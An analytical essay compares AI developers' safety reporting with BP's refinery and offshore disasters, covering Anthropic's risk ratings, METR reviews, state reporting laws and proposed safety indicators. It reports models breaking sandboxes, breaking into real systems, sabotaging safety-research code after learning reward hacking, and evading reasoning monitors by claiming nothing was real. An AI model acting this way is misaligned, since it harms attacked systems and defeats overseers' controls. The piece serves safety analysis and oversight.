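Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that contained signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within its bounds. When researchers built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. The full search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but hardly any of those transcripts gave a model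 the chance to attack a real company. Neither the exercise nor the search measures the probability that a deployed model will behave this way.

Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied closely. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Filters in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because their assessments relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. These results are closer to process safety indicators than most of what developers publish, because they describe the condition of particular barriers. But researchers ran the checks already knowing what the monitors needed to catch.

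### What a rating of "low" contains

Anthropic compiles its evidence in risk reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents. The rating was therefore partly a lagging indicator, since it responded to incidents that had already happened.

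Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating for misalignment on a chain of claims, most of them about likelihood. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

Readers can put very different numbers on these words. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 80 per cent. Another might choose 5 and 60 per cent. The chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then:

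**first reader: 1% × 20% = 0.2%**

**second reader: 5% × 40% = 2%**

Two risks could both be called low even if one is ten times the other. Anthropic may have good reason to avoid numbers it cannot defend, since a made-up percentage would look more precise without being better founded. But verbal ratings also make it hard to see whether risk is falling. In April, Anthropic called the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It rated the risk from Mythos 5 as low in August and gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November, although the rate of sandbox-breaking had fallen from 39 to 3.1 per cent between the two models.

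Anthropic says its rating could be wrong if models have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, if their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow, or if they recognise tests more often than it believes.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes one disclosure about a gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The filters were supposed to be working already, but the gap went unnoticed for eleven months and affected the company's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody can calculate a rate for AI-assisted attacks that have never happened, but a company can count the days on which a filter does not cover what it should. Such a count would have been useful as early as the second month of the gap.

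### What outside reviewers found

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

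A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it becomes more capable, even if nothing else changes. So METR's agreement is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors.

The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

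METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

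In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence also rested partly on the absence of bad news, since the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement could still be correct because it concerned public use, but a lack of reported incidents is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone has looked for them.

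In November METR returned to automated research with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

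Reviews of other developers are less detailed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR (2026) summarised the study in June and sorted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. Rating several companies' incidents on one scale is a step towards the common definitions that refiners adopted for leaks.

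Governments have done some checking too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model's capabilities.

### Independent ratings

In July, Anthropic topped the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, and Anthropic led in five, according to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

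A developer could rank first without doing well on catastrophic risk. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was failing to address "existential" threats.

Panels like this one depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they are better at grading policies and openness than at detecting faults. The Index appeared about two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure and three weeks before Anthropic's. At least one of Anthropic's incidents had happened by then, but the company had not noticed it, so no grader could have taken it into account. The offshore regulator's safety awards to BP had a similar limitation. The Institute is also an advocate, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

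### Evidence against the criticism

Anthropic publishes far more about catastrophic risk than BP did about process safety in its annual report for 2009, which had no leading indicators. Anthropic's August report disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored and unrestricted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* made many criticisms but gave the company credit for revealing more than it had to. In April the company admitted errors in its processes and wrote that this standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

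Developers have also acted on some of this information. Anthropic has no plans to release the internal model it calls Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. A company that cared only about its figures on everyday harms would have had little reason to do either, although the incidents had also become embarrassing by then, which may have given the companies another reason to act.

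Some critics think AI developers have the opposite problem from BP and neglect everyday harms in favor of catastrophic risk. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter by arguing that talk of hypothetical future risks distracts from the harm AI systems are already doing. Anthropic's transparency page gives this argument some support, because its main figures count the company's actions, such as banning accounts and reporting images, rather than the people harmed. On suicide and self-harm, the page refers readers to a protocol and gives no count.

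In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The allegations concern one developer, and no court has tested them yet. If the case goes far enough, it may make internal figures public, as the Macondo litigation did with BP's and Transocean's files.

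## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Writers on AI have drawn on industrial disasters for several years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show how pressure to keep launching can override safety. Writers have since added nuclear accidents and the Boeing 737 MAX, but they do not base the argument on Texas City or Deepwater Horizon.

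The closest argument from the oil industry is MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer. MIRI is a research institute that opposes building AI smarter than people. The engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until it is needed. By this definition, the broken second alarm at Texas City and the miswired blowout preventer at Macondo were hidden failures. The engineer fears that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones, because training a model to pass tests for deception may also make it better at deceiving the testers.

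The engineer also complains that refineries have decades of data and detailed models of cause and effect for estimating risk, while AI developers have benchmarks. A well-run refinery routinely limits the chance of one death from any single source to very roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. The engineer knew of no major AI developer that had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards.

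In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compared five developers' safety frameworks with practice in mature industries. They objected that the frameworks list dangers their writers could foresee but do not estimate the chance of having missed one. They prefer the petroleum industry's approach, in which investigators of accidents and near misses try to identify and document unknown risks, which a manager must then accept or reduce. BP's record supports their objection, because Texas City's list of its top 80 risks left out the unit that exploded. But staff never investigated most of the earlier releases from that unit's stack as safety events, so the record does not support their favorable view of the oil industry.

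*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes four mechanisms that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight. It argues that all four are visible at AI developers. *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn't Happening* (CleanTechnica, 2026) comes closest to the criticism of BP. It calls technology companies "great at tracking daily bugs" and contrasts this with planning for rare disasters.

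Applying the lesson of BP's misuse of injury rates to AI goes further than these writers do, and it has a weakness in common with their method. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in disaster. Many organisations under commercial pressure never have a catastrophe, so finding the same pressure at an AI developer is weak evidence that it will have one.

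### Does good everyday behaviour indicate low catastrophic risk?

BP's executives treated a low injury rate as evidence that explosions were unlikely, but Elliott and colleagues found no significant link between the two kinds of accident. Minor and serious failures may be more closely linked in AI, because the same model answers everyday questions and does the dangerous work. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason,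 such as teaching a security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than its flaws.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on real exercises where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in about 12 per cent of trials. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

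Everyday misbehaviour can therefore be a warning about an AI model in a way that a twisted ankle is not a warning about a relief valve. Everyday good behaviour is less informative. Suppose 5 models in 100 have a broad tendency to do harm, and everyday tests reveal bad behaviour in 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The chance that a particular model has the tendency is then:

**after a bad result: 3 ÷ (3 + 9.5) = 24%**

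**after a good result: 2 ÷ (2 + 85.5) ≈ 2.3%**

But if the developer keeps training every model until it passes, the good result provides no evidence and the chance is still 5 per cent, unless the training removed the tendency itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model shows why nobody can assume that it did.

None of this helps with deliberate misuse. A polite and truthful model may still know enough biology to help someone make a weapon.

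BP treated low injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. There is little sign that AI developers make this mistake so directly. Anthropic bases its rating of misalignment risk on claims about its models and safeguards, not on the number of accounts it bans. Barkett and colleagues describe a subtler version of the mistake, in which each model released without a disaster becomes a reason to trust the next one. METR openly acknowledged that its March review of Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on this kind of evidence.

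*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes developers for mistaking good benchmark scores for safety. A benchmark measures a model alone, whereas accidents often come from the way parts of a system interact. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit this description. In Anthropic's cases, a reckless model, an open internet connection and disabled filters all contributed.

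### Commercial pressure and changed commitments

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made evaluation faster and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true, since a shorter test is not necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

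Several companies have also changed their written commitments. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training if necessary. By March 2025 it had dropped that promise, as Collman and colleagues point out, though it still committed to pausing if it could not meet its own safety standards. A company that has not budgeted for a pause will find it harder to accept one.

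In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the policy again. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that no one would be helped if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. He may be right, but in saying so he concedes that competition changed the rule.

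Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It has to announce the change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise.

Early safety rules are often badly designed, so changing one is not always a sign of decay. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from eroding standards by whether a company's revisions follow new information about safety or moves by competitors.

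The evidence so far is mixed. Kaplan linked the February change to competitors. But according to Voss, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework. Some business customers lost access mid-task. NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI later delayed a model release over safety concerns. Voss also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic around the time of its February change because the company would not allow its technology in autonomous weapons. A judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August.

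These costly decisions contrast with BP's request for another round of cuts in late 2004. But a few cases that made the news cannot show which way the industry is moving. Barkett and colleagues recommend coding every revision of the companies' policies and comparing the dates with those of competitors' releases and safety incidents.

Employees have complained too. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company relies on trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that Robinson wanted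 releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

Earlier departures were similar. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

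Protest resignations are weaker evidence than the Telos study of Texas City, because Telos surveyed people who still worked at the refinery, whereas people who resign in protest are likely to be among the most worried. An anonymous survey of a developer's whole staff, with results for each team, would be much more informative. The Baker Panel's survey of BP's refineries shows that outsiders can run one in two weeks.

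The size of an AI developer's safety team does not show whether it can stop a model release. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That seems alarmingly few, but more resources do not guarantee better results. Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its equipment still worked less of the time.

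### What leaders and boards know

Leaders of AI companies do talk about catastrophe. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI capabilities to advance more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

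Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Even if those are their motives, companies that warn the public about a danger cannot later claim they did not know about it.

The contrast with BP is strongest for Texas City. Before Macondo, BP's leaders did talk about process safety, but the Gulf division's plans for preventing a blowout did not cover hired rigs such as the Deepwater Horizon.

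Anthropic has recently had similar gaps between its general warnings and its specific safeguards. The company had warned about biological misuse and about models acting on their own, yet it took months to notice the gap in its filters and the break-in of January 2026. Amodei could be entirely sincere in his essay and such faults could still remain. Barkett and colleagues make the same point in general terms, though they admit that the point is easier to assert than to verify.

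Directors need information about those particular faults, but little public evidence shows what they receive. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for sending the assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities, along with internal and outside feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. On paper, both arrangements are better than BP's, whose board committee saw company-wide totals that concealed the decline at Texas City.

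OpenAI's earlier board had a worse experience, according to Helen Toner, a member who voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023. She said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dispute, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the removal did not stem from concerns about product safety. That finding does not address whether Altman had misinformed the board.

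### Where the hazards differ

In a 2021 post quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" a very foolish mistake. Those practices are hard to apply to AI because they usually begin with a precise description of what the equipment should do. An engineer can specify the load a bridge must carry, but it is much harder to specify everything an AI agent should and should not do while it runs a business or a research project.

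The remedies at Texas City, such as a flare and automatic protection against overfilling, were already known, so BP's critics could point to things the company should have done. AI developers do not yet have a tested standard for making a very capable model reliably trustworthy.

People also disagree about whether the largest hazards of AI exist, whereas the refinery's managers knew that raffinate was flammable. MIRI's engineer considers human extinction a credible outcome of AI development and cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put its probability at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

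Kroll and colleagues draw on many of the same disasters as Barkett and colleagues but reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think it distracts from how AI causes harm within real organisations. Developers therefore cannot tell from the history of industrial accidents how they should divide their attention between everyday harms and catastrophes.

Equipment at Texas City stayed in service for decades, so its owners had years of start-up records to learn from. An AI developer may replace its best model within months. The rate of sandbox-breaking fell sharply between two Anthropic models, but results from earlier models are only a rough guide to how the next one will behave.

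Models may also behave differently during a test, so a better test may require concealing from the model that it is being tested. The level gauge at Texas City, by contrast, gave the same false reading whether or not an inspector was present, and engineers could find the fault in a workshop.

These differences matter most for the behaviour of the models themselves and much less for the controls around them. An internet connection left open by mistake, a filter with a gap and an unmonitored agent are ordinary failures with known remedies, so the comparison with BP is most useful for these controls.

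### Indicators a developer could keep

The table adapts process safety indicators to an AI developer. It is an illustration, not an agreed standard.

| Indicator | Type | Fault it could reveal | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety actions past their deadline | Leading | Known problems that nobody has fixed | Extend deadlines or close actions on paper |
| Share of agent activity reviewed | Leading | Agents working without supervision | Review mostly harmless activity, or review it carelessly |
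| Share of planted violations that safeguards miss | Leading | Monitors and filters that do not work | Plant obvious violations or warn the team |
| Days on which a safeguard was off or incomplete | Leading | Gaps in protection | Define the safeguard narrowly |
| Unauthorised actions by models, by severity | Lagging | Failures of containment | Search less, or blame the test set-up |
| Time between an incident and its discovery | Lagging | Failures that stay hidden | Never search old records |

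The share of activity reviewed is particularly easy to misread. Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally busy agents, 20 of which can change security controls or the code that trains new models. If it monitors only the other 980, it can report that it reviews 98 per cent of agent activity, even though it reviews none of the activity that could do the most damage. Separate figures for each level of access would be a better indicator.

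The last indicator, average time to discovery, can make a company look worse for being honest. Finding the January break-in would have worsened Anthropic's average, and a company that never looked would have reported a better figure. Directors should therefore see how much a company has searched as well as what it has found.

Planted violations avoid the main problem with counting catastrophes, which is that there are too few to learn from. A developer can repeat such a test as often as it likes. If a monitor catches every violation in n independent tests, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

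**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

Fifty tests without a miss rule out failure rates above about 6 per cent, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1 per cent. These figures hold only if the planted violations resemble real ones, because a monitor that catches 3,000 crude attempts may still miss a subtle one. Someone outside the team should design the tests, for the same reason that someone outside the maintenance department should have checked the repairs at Texas City.

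Barkett and colleagues also want developers to respond to safety objections in writing and escalate them to someone other than the managers responsible for the release. The number of unanswered objections would be another useful indicator, although a company could lower it by discouraging objections.

### Reporting and audit laws

BP adopted the Baker Panel's recommendations voluntarily, whereas several American states now impose some comparable duties on AI developers by law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's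 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Remedy for BP | Nearest duty for AI developers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading and lagging indicators | Publish a safety framework (California and New York) | Common definitions, so that outsiders can compare companies |
| A trusting culture, with regular surveys | Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous reporting channel (California) | Surveys of people who have not complained |
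| Monitoring by the board | Send directors the internal reports and responses every quarter (California) | Overdue actions and test failures that nobody reports |
| Independent monitoring and better audits | Annual independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Audits before 2028 |

The states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports are useful, but California's definition leaves out many near misses. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An incident without such harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to evade controls, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

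The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 injured nobody, as far as is known, and the company attributed them to recklessness rather than deception. They may therefore have fallen outside the duty to report, even though they revealed more about the company's safeguards than a year of account bans did. Similarly, the vapour clouds at Texas City that did not ignite were missing from the site's injury rate because they injured nobody.

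*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that reporting could bring AI practices closer to those of industries such as aviation. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the American aviation system that lets people report safety problems anonymously and without blame. Such a system could collect near misses that the state laws do not cover. It would also need protection against false entries like those on Transocean's rigs.

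New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which a company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about every 18 hours. The largest developers have far more revenue, so mandatory disclosure may influence them more than the fine does, especially if customers, insurers or investors read the reports.

Illinois's audits could do more, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own framework would repeat the weakness the CSB found in the offshore rules after Macondo. An auditor who planted violations and inspected the agents with the most access would learn whether the safeguards work. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators to have funding from sources other than the developer and access that does not depend on its cooperation. METR's reviews of Anthropic, however candid, relied on access the company chose to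 give.

Someone also has to act on the results. Auditors at Texas City repeatedly reported faults that the refinery already knew about.
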